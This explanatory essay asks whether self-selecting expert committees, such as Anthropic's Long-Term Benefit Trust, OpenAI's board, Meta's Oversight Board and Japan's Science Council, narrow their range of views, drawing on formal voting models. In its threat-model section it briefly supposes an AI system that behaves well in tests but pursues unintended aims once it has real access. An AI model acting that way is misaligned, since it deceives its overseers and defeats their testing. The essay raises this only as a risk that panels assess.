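# Self-perpetuating expert committees and the range of views in AI safety advice

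## What does it mean for a committee to perpetuate itself?

A self-perpetuating committee is a body whose sitting members choose its new members, or control the choice in practice. The arrangement is old and common. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) gives university departments, the National Academy of Sciences and the Freemasons as examples. This procedure is usually called co-optation. *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) defines it as incumbents periodically selecting new members under some voting rule.

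Self-perpetuation matters in artificial intelligence because governments and AI companies now turn to small groups of experts to advise on the safety of AI systems or to oversee the people who build them. Some of these groups choose their own successors, including the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the AI company Anthropic. People who design such bodies want to protect them from pressure by politicians and investors. Others fear that a panel accountable to nobody will keep appointing people who share its assumptions, and will stop hearing about the dangers those assumptions leave out.

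### Two meanings of co-optation

In sociology, "cooptation" often has a different meaning. Philip Selznick used the term in a 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations in the American South. The agency faced powerful farming interests in its region and took their representatives into its own decision-making. Selznick defined cooptation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in *Philip Selznick*, Betz 1964). It could be formal, when the agency needed to look legitimate to the public, or informal, when it had to come to terms with a particular centre of power.

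Selznick used a separate term, "co-option", for leaders choosing new leaders. He applied it to Communist parties, where incumbents vetted the candidates and an election amounted to a promotion. Betz describes co-option as a security measure to keep the doctrine pure and the elite in place. Co-option is much closer to what people fear from a self-perpetuating committee.

Absorption and self-selection should affect a committee's range of views in opposite ways. Absorption brings in people who disagree, in the hope of taming them, as when a company invites its sharpest critic onto an advisory panel. Self-selection may keep such people out, for example when a panel replaces a retiring member with her former student. But one appointment can be both, since absorption is a motive and self-selection is a procedure. Sitting members may vote a critic in so that he will stop criticising. This makes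 it hard to judge a committee's range of views by counting its members' opinions, because an absorbed critic looks just like a dissenter who gets a real hearing.

### Who fills the seat

The appointing authority is the person or body with the power to fill a seat. In a self-perpetuating committee, the members hold that power. In other committees it belongs to a minister, a company's board, or a wider membership that votes, such as all the fellows of a learned society. Selection can also involve chance. Ancient Athens filled its council by lot, and some research funders now draw lots among the applications that reviewers think good enough. If an expert panel were chosen by lot, somebody would still have to decide who counts as qualified. Those people make up the candidate pool, and whoever draws up the list keeps a good part of the power that a lottery appears to remove.

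Many bodies mix these rules, and some change them. Japan's national academy, the Science Council of Japan, has had four. According to its own chronology, members were first elected by popular vote in December 1948. A 1984 amendment replaced the election with recommendations from academic societies. Since 2005 the Council has selected its own members and sent the names to the prime minister. The latest rule came with a law that turned the Council from a state organ into a separate corporation on 1 October 2026. At its first general meeting under that law, the Council elected a new president, Kato Kazuto, who had promised to protect the independence of scholarship, according to *学術会議が法人に/新会長「学術の独立性守る」* (2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗.

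The Science Council of Japan's new selection rule combines members' votes with outside advice. According to the official *Summary of the Science Council of Japan Bill*, from Japanese Law Translation, the general meeting still picks the members, but from candidates whom a selection committee proposes. The committee follows guidelines that it drafts after hearing a group of advisers from outside the Council, and the general meeting must approve them. In *Science for Society, Yes, but How?*, Odanaka (2025) thinks the final choice will probably fall back on co-optation, but expects the Council to lose some autonomy. Odanaka is an officer of the Council and so not neutral, but the structure supports this reading, since outsiders advise and members vote. The founding intake had a different process, in which the selectors were chosen through consultations between the Council's president and academics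 designated by the prime minister, according to Japan Press Weekly's (2025) description of the plan.

The rule on paper can also differ from the rule in practice. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and argues that real authority depends on who has the information. Under the *Act on the Science Council of Japan* (1948), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, the prime minister appointed the Council's 210 members, half of them every three years, on the Council's recommendation. A prime minister filling 105 seats across every discipline from law to particle physics had very little information with which to judge candidates, so the real choice lay with the Council.

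In October 2020 Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide refused to appoint six of the 105 people the Science Council of Japan had nominated as members. Japan Press Weekly's *Science Council of Japan president says Suga's nomination refusal is 'serious problem'* (2020) called the move unprecedented, and the Japan Sociological Society protested in its *Statement on the Refusal to Appoint New Members to the 25th Term* (2020) that nobody had made the reason clear. The Council had less control over its own membership in October than in September, even though Parliament had not changed the appointment rule.

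Conversely, members may vote on every newcomer and still have little control over who joins if a company's staff give them a shortlist of two. To classify a committee, one therefore has to find out who wrote the shortlist and whether anyone has ever removed a name from it.

### The case for letting members choose

Defenders of co-optation point out that a politician who fills the seats can leave out people whose advice was unwelcome. Members who hope for another term know this and may soften their advice without being asked. Odanaka recounts that in 1963 the Science Council declared it undesirable for an American nuclear submarine to dock in Japan, which put it at odds with the government. A council whose members depended on the cabinet for their seats would have had good reason to keep quiet.

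The debate on the new Japanese law gave the defenders another argument. The responsible minister, Sakai Manabu, told a parliamentary committee that members who repeatedly made ideological or partisan arguments might face dismissal, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Bill on national academy may exclude academics* (2025). The outlet is on the left and opposed the law, but the remark still shows the difficulty, because the effect of such a rule depends on who decides which arguments are partisan. Odanaka holds that some tension between scientists and government is always necessary, and that control over membership helps to maintain it. *Concerns Over Autonomy and Independence of Japan's National Academy* (2023), from the research network Future Earth, likewise called for member selection free from any intervention. Odanaka calls co-optation, the Japanese arrangement of 2005, the de facto standard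 among national academies in developed countries.

The same reasoning applies to investors. If a safety panel can delay a profitable product, a board under pressure to release it has every reason to fill the next vacancy with somebody more obliging. The board can't do this if the panel fills its own vacancies, but it can still influence the panel through funding. In Japan, the old law required the national treasury to pay the Council's expenses, whereas under the new one the government "may" pay a subsidy of whatever amount seems necessary, and Odanaka assumes that the government will judge what is necessary. A panel with complete control of its membership can also depend on others for access to the systems it is supposed to examine.

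Competence is another argument for letting members choose new members. It takes an expert to tell a very good candidate from a merely plausible one, so an outside authority without that expertise will end up asking the experts. If Aghion and Tirole are right that real authority follows information, the insiders get much of the choice anyway, and open co-optation at least makes clear who is responsible. Moisson and Tirole point out a limit to this argument. People may judge talent well in their own field or approach and badly outside it, and a majority that cannot recognise a good candidate from the other camp becomes more prone to entrenchment, which means choosing weaker but like-minded candidates to keep control of future appointments.

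The last argument for self-perpetuation is continuity. A body that guards against a danger decades away has to outlast several governments and many chief executives, and members who choose their successors can look for people who care about the original purpose. In Betz's account, Selznick counted continuity of policy and a shared outlook on the organisation's purpose among the things any organisation must protect to survive. This argument is strong but awkward, because a shared outlook is also what the critics fear. It works best if members can share a purpose without sharing other views. For example, they can agree that a panel exists to prevent catastrophes from AI and disagree completely about where a catastrophe would come from.

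### The worry, in four claims

When Japan's governing party took up the reform of the Science Council in 2020, its project team complained that pure co-optation lacked transparency, and proposed that outside bodies such as business organisations should recommend candidates. That is a complaint about procedure. The worry about a narrowing range of views goes further, and it has the form of a chain:

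1. Sitting members favour candidates who think as they do.
2. Over successive appointments, this preference makes the range of views on the committee narrower than the range among qualified people.
3. The narrower committee judges worse.
4. Nobody outside can put the error right.

Homophily is the preference for people like oneself. It can concern sex, class or friendship, but the relevant kind here is a preference for people with similar opinions or methods. One could test for it by checking whether members rate equally accomplished candidates differently depending on which side the candidates take in a dispute.

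Even if members prefer people like themselves, whether the range of views shrinks depends on how they vote. In Alon and colleagues' model, every member votes for whichever of two candidates has opinions closer to their own, yet a growing group that requires unanimity ends up admitting only people near the extremes of opinion. A narrower range also does no harm if the missing views were worthless, as when a committee of astronomers has no astrologer. Showing harm requires showing that the missing people knew something or would have caught a mistake.

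The claim that self-perpetuating committees are hard to correct from outside is the one defenders of co-optation most need to answer, because the protection they value causes the problem. Whatever stops a vindictive minister from removing an honest adviser also stops a fair-minded one from breaking up a clique. Japan's parliament did eventually rewrite the Science Council's rules, so the Council was never beyond outside control, but the two sides disagree about whether the change was a correction or an intrusion. Less drastically, a rival panel can publish a contrary opinion, or a government can decline to follow advice, but these options count for much less if the committee has the last word instead of an advisory role.

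### What a narrow panel might miss

Experts who share assumptions about which questions matter and what counts as evidence form a school of thought. In AI safety, these assumptions often show in a person's threat model, their account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm.

Three members of a panel might read the same file on a new AI system and each worry about something different. The first worries about loss of control. Training may have left the system with aims that its developers never intended, and it may behave well in tests but act on those aims once it has access to real computers and money. The second expects the system to do what people tell it, and fears that a small group might use it to make a pathogen that they could never have made alone. The third thinks both of them are worried about the wrong risk. He thinks that even if no machine malfunctions and nobody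 commits a crime, firms and governments will hand over work and decisions to AI one sensible step at a time, because their competitors do, until most people have nothing left to bargain with.

These three would ask for different evidence. The first wants tests for deception, and the second wants trials of how much the system helps a novice in a laboratory. The third needs evidence about labour markets and political institutions, which no test of a single system can supply. If most of the panel comes from a school that trusts only experiments on AI systems, the third expert's account will rank low whatever its merits. It is then a dissenting threat model, meaning that the majority rejects it or ranks it low but some qualified experts defend it. Once he retires, the panel may stop asking about the idea without having refuted it.

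### Like minds without self-selection

A panel can be homogeneous, with members who share similar views, training or methods, even if it didn't choose its own members. Homogeneity can have several causes, and an obvious one is the candidate pool. Suppose that four in five qualified people belong to the same school of thought, and that a lottery fills ten seats without favouring anyone. The panel will have eight or more members from that school about two times in three, and no members from outside it about one time in nine.

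Capture is different again, and means that a body is steered towards the interests of those it advises on or regulates. Ten academics who trained in the same two laboratories and never took a company's money are homogeneous, but there is no reason to call them captured. An engineer, a lawyer and an economist who all consult for the same AI developer may use very different methods and still be lenient towards their client. A panel can become captured through a minister's appointments as easily as through choosing its own members.

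If a self-selecting committee is like-minded, or close to industry, that alone is little evidence that self-selection made it so. One could test whether the appointment rule is responsible by comparing the committee with its candidate pool, or with a body that draws on the same pool under another rule. A third option is to follow one body through a change of rule. The Science Council of Japan, with its changes in 1984, 2005 and 2026, seems well suited to this, except that Japanese politics and the sciences themselves also changed over those forty years. The remedy depends on the cause. If the pool is responsible, giving a minister the power of appointment will change very little, and if consultancy fees are responsible, the fees need reform.

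## Which AI safety bodies choose their own members?

Few of the bodies that advise on AI safety or oversee it choose their own members. The clearest case is the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The trust has five seats, and its trustees vote on who joins them. They have no financial stake in the company, but they can elect and remove most of its board of directors. OpenAI's non-profit board and Meta's Oversight Board also have a large say in filling their own vacancies, though their arrangements with the companies they oversee differ.

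When it introduced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that ordinary company law pushes directors towards the interests of stockholders, who elect them and can sue them. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against profit but gives them no reason to do so. It wanted most of its directors to be chosen by people with no financial stake in the company. It had in mind rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to check a new model carefully for catastrophic risks or hurry it to market.

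### How a trustee gets a seat

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. It looked for thoughtful people of strong character with "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". The trustees were to elect later members themselves. Trustees serve one-year terms, so those who want to stay presumably need their colleagues' support each year.

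Such a short term makes dissent risky, because a majority of trustees could decline to renew a colleague who disagrees with them. On a committee with long terms, the majority would have to wait or find grounds for dismissal. Short terms would also let a majority that wanted new views bring them in within a year.

Anthropic also has some part in the choice. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026, the company wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". This could mean anything from a courtesy call before the vote to the company writing the shortlist, in which case the trust would be self-perpetuating in name only. The pseudonymous loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that the trust agreement may also contain further rules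 on selection.

The company's founding choice also has a lasting effect, because five people whom the board had picked became the electorate for everybody after them.

### What the trustees can do

The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value and no vote on general stockholder business but lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors. In 2023, Anthropic planned to phase this power in, with the number of seats tied to dates and money raised, and promised the trust a majority of the board within four years. By October 2026 the trust controlled four of the seven seats, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

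The trust has the right to fill four board seats, but only three of them were occupied when loops listed the board on 7 October 2026. The three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Stockholders had elected the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the others on that date.

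Anthropic says in the registration statement for its share offering that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The company must notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under Anthropic's safety policy as it stood in 2025, the trustees also received reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but as loops reads it, the trust would have to act through the directors it has elected.

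A trustee who worries most about a gradual handover of decisions to AI can't order a study of it, but she can raise it with the board and vote for a director who takes it seriously. Her vote may matter more than it seems. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, so the trustees' choice of directors has already shaped who oversees safety at the company.

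### The founders' vote

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and at the same time gave its founders a special vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, described the plan, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, kept it. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November.

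Seven co-founders jointly hold one share of another special kind, Class F. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder business, including the election of every director outside the trust's seats. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't form a majority, the votes are divided in the same proportions as public stockholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the arrangement, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

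The way the trust chooses its members will probably matter more in twenty years than it does now. The founders currently elect a minority of the board and manage the company, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. By then the trust's members will have chosen new members many times, and the founders who might have objected to a narrow choice will have gone.

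Because the trust controls Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, KSL reports. Nominating committees normally propose candidates for the board, so a trust meant to make directors more independent of management has made it easier for a senior manager to influence who becomes a director.

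Outsiders can read the registration statement and the certificate of incorporation, which fixes the powers of each kind of share. According to loops, the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, was not public on 7 October 2026, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might oblige the trust to pick directors in certain ways. Loops thought the share offering might make both documents public. They may now be among the 33 exhibits to the October filing that Rijo (2026) counted in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Without the trust agreement, outsiders can't check how many votes a new trustee needs, or on what grounds the other trustees could remove one before the year is up.

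### Nine trustees, by field

Nine people had served on the trust by October 2026. The board chose the first five, and the trustees elected the other four.

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | in office | Global health charity |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | by October 2026 | Development charity |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | by October 2026 | Effective-altruism charity |
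| Jason Matheny | 2023 | December 2023 | Policy research, national security |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | April 2024 | Technical AI safety research |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | in office | National security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | August 2026 | Law |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | in office | Economics, central banking |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | in office | Astrophysics |

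The first five had a good deal in common. Three ran charities, and two had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Robinson led the American arm of Effective Ventures, an umbrella group for the movement's organisations, and Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists follow.

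The trustees' recent appointments do not suggest that they prefer people from their own line of work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he headed, and that Christiano left four months later for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Shah, Bahl and Robinson, all from charities, were left to fill the two vacancies. They did not fill the first until June 2025, when they chose Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain. The trust has since added a judge, an economist and a physicist. In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed his work on how economies react to disruption, an area of expertise new to the trust.

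The trust's members have come from a wider range of fields since it began to elect them itself. This is weak evidence against the idea that members simply choose people like themselves, because there have been only four appointments and the company may have suggested some of the names. A company preparing to sell shares also has its own reasons to welcome a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

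The trust has narrowed in one respect, because no technical AI safety researcher has sat on it since Christiano left in April 2024, although AI safety comes first in the list of expertise that Anthropic's filing gives for the trustees. Mowshowitz judges that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". All four elected trustees have also held high public office in the United States or advised its politicians or government, which a list of their disciplines would not show. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs, for example, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence.

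A trustee's field is a poor guide to their views on AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun has long dismissed the idea. A panel with both of them would look narrow in a table like the one above, but they would disagree about almost everything that matters here. Conversely, a judge, an economist and a physicist might all get their picture of AI risk from the same briefings. If the company they oversee writes those briefings, their varied careers will not help much.

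The selection criteria could also filter views in a way that a list of the trustees' jobs would not show. The board wanted people who understood AI's risks and trajectory, and whoever selects them has to decide what counts as understanding. A company that builds such powerful systems might not invite an expert who thinks nobody should build them, and the expert might refuse an invitation. Individual trustees' arguments or votes would be better evidence. Anthropic (2026) closes its annual Public Benefit Report with a commentary from the trustees, but a joint statement shows disagreement only if its signatories choose to record it.

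Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026, about seven months after joining, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he acted improperly as a trustee. But if trustees can hope for senior jobs at the company, they have a reason to please it, and the company could gain undue influence over them however they are appointed.

### Can stockholders overrule the trust?

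Critics have doubted from early on that the trustees have real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. If this is right, it hardly matters how the trustees choose their successors, because the trust could act only with the stockholders' permission.

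The provision behind this objection existed in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) lists three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent, which protects stockholders if the trustees use their power badly.

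Anthropic defended this last provision by arguing that the trust was an experiment. People rarely get a new institution right at the first attempt, so there had to be a way to fix a bad design even if the trustees objected. To stop investors from using this power lightly, the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, on the theory that fewer fixes will be needed by then and more will be at stake. The reasoning is sensible, but its force depends on how high the threshold is. At 60%, a few large investors could overrule the trustees, whereas at 95% investors would find it very hard to do so.

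Loops found no clause in the certificate of incorporation that lets other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allows the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one, but only if the trust consents. Loops concludes that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

The founders' new share probably changes who can use the provision. If a supermajority means a fraction of all general votes, and the Class F share counts towards it, then outside investors cannot reach it alone, because they hold only 49.9%. The founders would need about a third of the investors' votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, and about half to reach three-quarters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Anthropic has created another share class for its employees, Class E, which carries votes on a few limited matters. On either reading,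 the new share makes it harder for investors to overrule the trustees and easier for the founders to do so.

The override also partly addresses the worry that nobody outside a self-perpetuating committee can correct it, since stockholders can correct this one. But they are most likely to act against trustees who cost the company money. If the trustees stopped listening to experts with an unfashionable account of how AI could cause harm, few stockholders would notice, and some might approve.

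### OpenAI's self-electing board

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a non-profit parent whose directors elect their own successors. In November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, and two new members formed the new board.

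The old directors had formally chosen the new ones, but they had done so while bargaining with people who could have emptied the company of staff within a week. Letting members choose their successors protects them from somebody who wants to appoint their replacements, but not from somebody who can destroy the organization they oversee. Anthropic's trustees could find themselves in the same position, regardless of the terms of their trust agreement.

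OpenAI's parent took the name OpenAI Foundation in a reorganisation in October 2025. It appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. At that time nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. They included Altman, the chief executive, who therefore had a vote on the people who were supposed to oversee him. By contrast, none of Anthropic's trustees is a director of the company.

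The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay the release of a model over safety concerns. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, Altman left, the committee gained this power, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under the 2025 arrangement, Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the board of the business.

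The Foundation's board, not the committee itself, chooses which directors serve on the committee. The committee's range of views can therefore be no broader than the board's, and the board could change the committee's membership if it found the committee too strict. Because the board elects its own members, the range of threat models on the committee depends on choices that committee members make together with the other directors.

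### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews how Meta moderates posts on Facebook and Instagram. AI safety is not its main work, though some of its cases concern AI-generated images. But it has the most elaborate rules of the bodies discussed here. As at Anthropic, the company helped make the first appointments. Meta picked four co-chairs, and together they chose the other founding members in 2020.

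Under the board's charter, a committee of sitting members picks candidates for later vacancies, and the trustees of a separate trust, which holds the money Meta provides, formally appoint them. Meta and members of the public can suggest names. If the trustees nearly always accept the committee's choice, the board in practice chooses its own members, much as the Science Council of Japan did while prime ministers appointed everyone it recommended.

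Oversight Board members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three. The trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases. A dissenter on the board therefore has a much more secure seat than one on Anthropic's trust, who may face a vote by colleagues every year. The open call for names also gives outsiders a small way into the candidate pool, though the sitting members still decide whom to choose.

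### Advice and power

National academies choose their own members even though their role is purely advisory. But among the bodies that AI and social media companies have created, those with a say in their own membership also have some power to make decisions. Anthropic's trustees choose most of the board's members. OpenAI's Foundation appoints the directors of the business, and its safety committee can delay a release. Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the board's policy recommendations.

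Whoever wants the advice usually picks the members of a purely advisory panel. Public authorities choose the members of the United Nations' and European Union's scientific panels on AI, and companies choose their own advisers. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested the choice of one member. The council had no say over its membership and could not stop the company from ending it. A company risks little by inviting a critic onto such a panel, so she may get in more easily than she would on a body with power, but the company can stop listening to her at any time.

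## Does choosing one's own successors narrow a committee's views?

In most formal models, members who prefer people like themselves narrow their committee's range of views, but seldom to a single opinion. The amount of narrowing depends on the voting rule, the number of candidates and how well members can judge people whose views differ from their own. Members in the simplest model care only about opinions and never think ahead, while those in a richer model also want talented colleagues and worry about who will control the next appointment.

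### Voting for the nearer candidate

Alon and colleagues place every opinion on a line from 0 to 1. In AI safety, 0 might stand for the view that the main danger is people misusing AI, and 1 for the view that it is AI systems escaping human control. Each round has two candidates, whose opinions are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. Each member votes for the candidate whose opinion is closer to their own, and the winner joins permanently, so the group keeps growing.

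Suppose the candidates stand at 0.3 and 0.8. Members below the halfway point, 0.55, vote for the first, and members above it vote for the second. The median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, is always on the winning side, so under majority rule the group always admits the candidate closer to her. If she stands at 0.5, the candidate at 0.3 wins.

With the median at 0.5, a candidate at 0.1 loses to any rival between 0.1 and 0.9, and so wins only 20% of the time. A candidate at any point x in the lower half wins with probability 2x. Each round has two candidates, so the density of newcomers at x is twice that, or 4x. The upper half mirrors the lower, so the density forms a triangle, with zero at each end and a peak in the middle. As newcomers come to outnumber the founders, the distribution of the whole group's views takes on this shape.

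Half of all candidates have opinions below 0.25 or above 0.75, but only 25% of members do. For opinions below 0.1 or above 0.9, the shares are 20% of candidates and 4% of members. The variance of opinion, a measure of spread, falls by half, from 1/12 to 1/24. The narrowing stops there, so the group has fewer people with unusual views but never loses them altogether.

A longer shortlist makes the narrowing worse. If members compare the candidates in pairs, the one closest to the median beats all the others. The share of members from the outer quarters then halves with each extra candidate, from 25% with two candidates to about 3% with five.

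A model in *Decision System Engineering* (2026) also suggests that choosing one's own successors can narrow a committee's views. In the model, a team of twelve has members of two types, who leave at random. The team fills each vacancy with the highest-scoring of sixty applicants, but each member adds a bonus to the scores of applicants of their own type. At a 7–5 split, 58.3% of departures come from the larger type, so it tends to shrink unless it gets at least that share of new hires. It gets that share once the bonus reaches about 0.9, where 1 is roughly the standard deviation of scores within a type. This threshold falls as the number of applicants grows, because the best applicants of each type are then so close in quality that a small bonus can decide between them. From a 9–3 split, a team typically takes 12 replacements to return to balance with no bonus, 56 with a bonus of 1, and 1,331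 with a bonus of 1.5.

The founders also have a large influence on a committee's later views. Suppose Alon and colleagues' group starts with its median at 0.25. Candidates just below the median do as well as those just above it, but one from the upper half of the line also gets in when both candidates come from there. These newcomers pull the median towards the centre, though extremely slowly. By the model's formula, a group of 500 with a median of 0.25 would have to grow to about 200,000 before its median reached 0.4. This version exaggerates the founders' influence because nobody leaves, but a company that picks a panel's first members may still be choosing the panel's centre of opinion for a long time.

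A minister at 0.5 who always appointed the nearer of two candidates would produce the same triangle, so the narrowing does not require self-selection. But ministers change. If two ministers at 0.25 and 0.75 took turns, the outer quarters would hold about 44% of the seats, close to their share of candidates. In this model, the preference for similar people causes the narrowing, and self-selection makes it last because the median view of those choosing stays much the same.

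### Requiring more than a majority

In Alon and colleagues' model, requiring unanimity to admit a member makes a group less uniform. Suppose the members' views range from 0.2 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each member prefers the closer of two candidates. They all prefer the same candidate only if the midpoint between the candidates is above 0.8 or below 0.2. If it is above 0.8, both candidates must be above 0.6, and the group admits the less extreme one. A candidate at 0.5 can never get in, because the member at 0.2 or the one at 0.8 always prefers the rival.

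At first, about 16% of rounds produce a new member. Eventually people at 0.1 and 0.9 join. After that, the group adds only people at the extremes, below 0.2 or above 0.8, and does so in about 4% of rounds.

This result depends on members comparing the two candidates without asking whether either is acceptable. A real committee that insisted on consensus would probably look for a candidate everyone found acceptable. Fenoaltea, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Phase transitions in growing groups*, let members judge each candidate separately and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, the founders all belong to one type, candidates come equally from two types, and members sometimes mistake a candidate's type.

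If one randomly chosen member decides each admission, even rare mistakes eventually lead to an evenly mixed group, because people who got in by mistake admit others like themselves. If two members must agree, the founders' type keeps a majority as long as members make mistakes less than 25% of the time. If they make mistakes 10% of the time, the founders' type keeps about 98% of a very large group. Requiring consensus therefore seems to keep a uniform group uniform, but it also seems to prevent a divided group from admitting new members.

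A founder's veto can also backfire. Alon and colleagues place views on a scale from 0 to 1 and consider a founder at 1 who blocks whichever of two candidates is further away, while the other still needs a certain share of the group's votes. If that share is more than half, newcomers end up closer and closer to 0. The founder's preferred candidate can get enough votes only when the rival is even closer to 0, so the founder keeps accepting the nearer of two distant candidates. A company with a veto over new members of its safety panel could have the same problem if the panel also required a supermajority.

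Most expert panels have a fixed number of seats. For these, Alon and colleagues model a vote in which the other members choose between a member whose term is ending and a challenger. They study the worst case, in which an adversary picks both candidates. Suppose five members hold positions 1 to 5 on an endless line. The adversary puts the member at 1 up against a challenger at 6. The members at 4 and 5 prefer the challenger, who wins if two of the four votes are enough. The member at 2 then faces a challenger at 7, and so on. After five rounds, all the original members have been replaced and the committee holds positions 6 to 10, although every voter chose the nearer candidate each time.

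Requiring one more vote stops this. If a challenger needs three of the four votes, the committee's median can never move more than twice the original spread of opinion beyond the edge of the original range. If all four must agree, no newcomer's views can lie beyond that edge by more than the original spread.

One drawback of a very high voting threshold is that one member may become irreplaceable. Alon and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the required share of votes is above about three-quarters. For example, suppose one member stands between two equal camps that are far apart. Any challenger to her is nearer one camp, so the other camp prefers to keep her. She is safe as long as neither camp moves towards her. One camp can supply only about half of all the votes, so above the three-quarters mark, replacing someone in the other camp also takes more than half of that camp's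 own votes. Below it, someone manipulating the process can use one camp's votes to move the other gradually until a challenger can beat her.

Probably nobody would have this much control over a real panel. But a person who writes the shortlist and decides when each seat comes up has more influence over the panel's views than one would expect when members vote freely.

### When members also want talent

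Moisson and Tirole model an organisation whose members think ahead and want new members who are both able and similar to themselves. The organisation has an even number of seats and two camps. When a random member leaves, the others choose a replacement by majority vote from two candidates, one from each camp. Either candidate may be talented or mediocre.

A talented newcomer brings each colleague a benefit s over their time together, while a like-minded newcomer brings a benefit b to colleagues from the same camp. If the talent-to-similarity ratio, s/b, is below 1, the majority always hires from its own camp and the committee becomes uniform. When the ratio is above 1, members would choose a talented outsider over a mediocre ally if they didn't have to consider later appointments.

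Suppose a departure leaves a six-seat committee with three members from camp A and two from camp B. A's candidate is mediocre and B's is talented. If A's members hire their own candidate, the committee splits 4–2, and they will have at least three of the five votes at the next vacancy. If they hire B's candidate, the split is 3–3. The next member to leave is then equally likely to come from either camp, so B has a one-half chance of gaining control. For an A member who assumes he will stay, the chance is two in five, because only two of the other five members belong to his camp.

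Control matters most when two candidates are equally good, since the majority can then choose its own candidate without giving up quality. The members of A must therefore weigh gaining one talented colleague now against many small advantages later.

Moisson and Tirole find two thresholds for how much committee members value talent relative to similarity. Below the lower threshold, a slim majority entrenches itself by hiring from its own camp even when the other candidate is better. Above the higher one, it hires the better candidate. Between the two, either behaviour can sustain itself, because the majority will hire on merit if it trusts the other camp to do the same after taking over, and entrench if it doesn't. One camp with a strong preference for its own people can therefore lead both to entrench, which leaves both worse off.

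The equations in Moisson and Tirole's *Online Appendix for "Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations"* can be used to calculate the thresholds for the six-seat case. Suppose A's candidate is better one time in five, B's is better one time in five, and otherwise they are equally good. If members care about later appointments almost as much as the next one, the thresholds are about 1.85 and 3.2. If they halve the weight of future benefits with every vacancy, the lower threshold drops to about 1.16.

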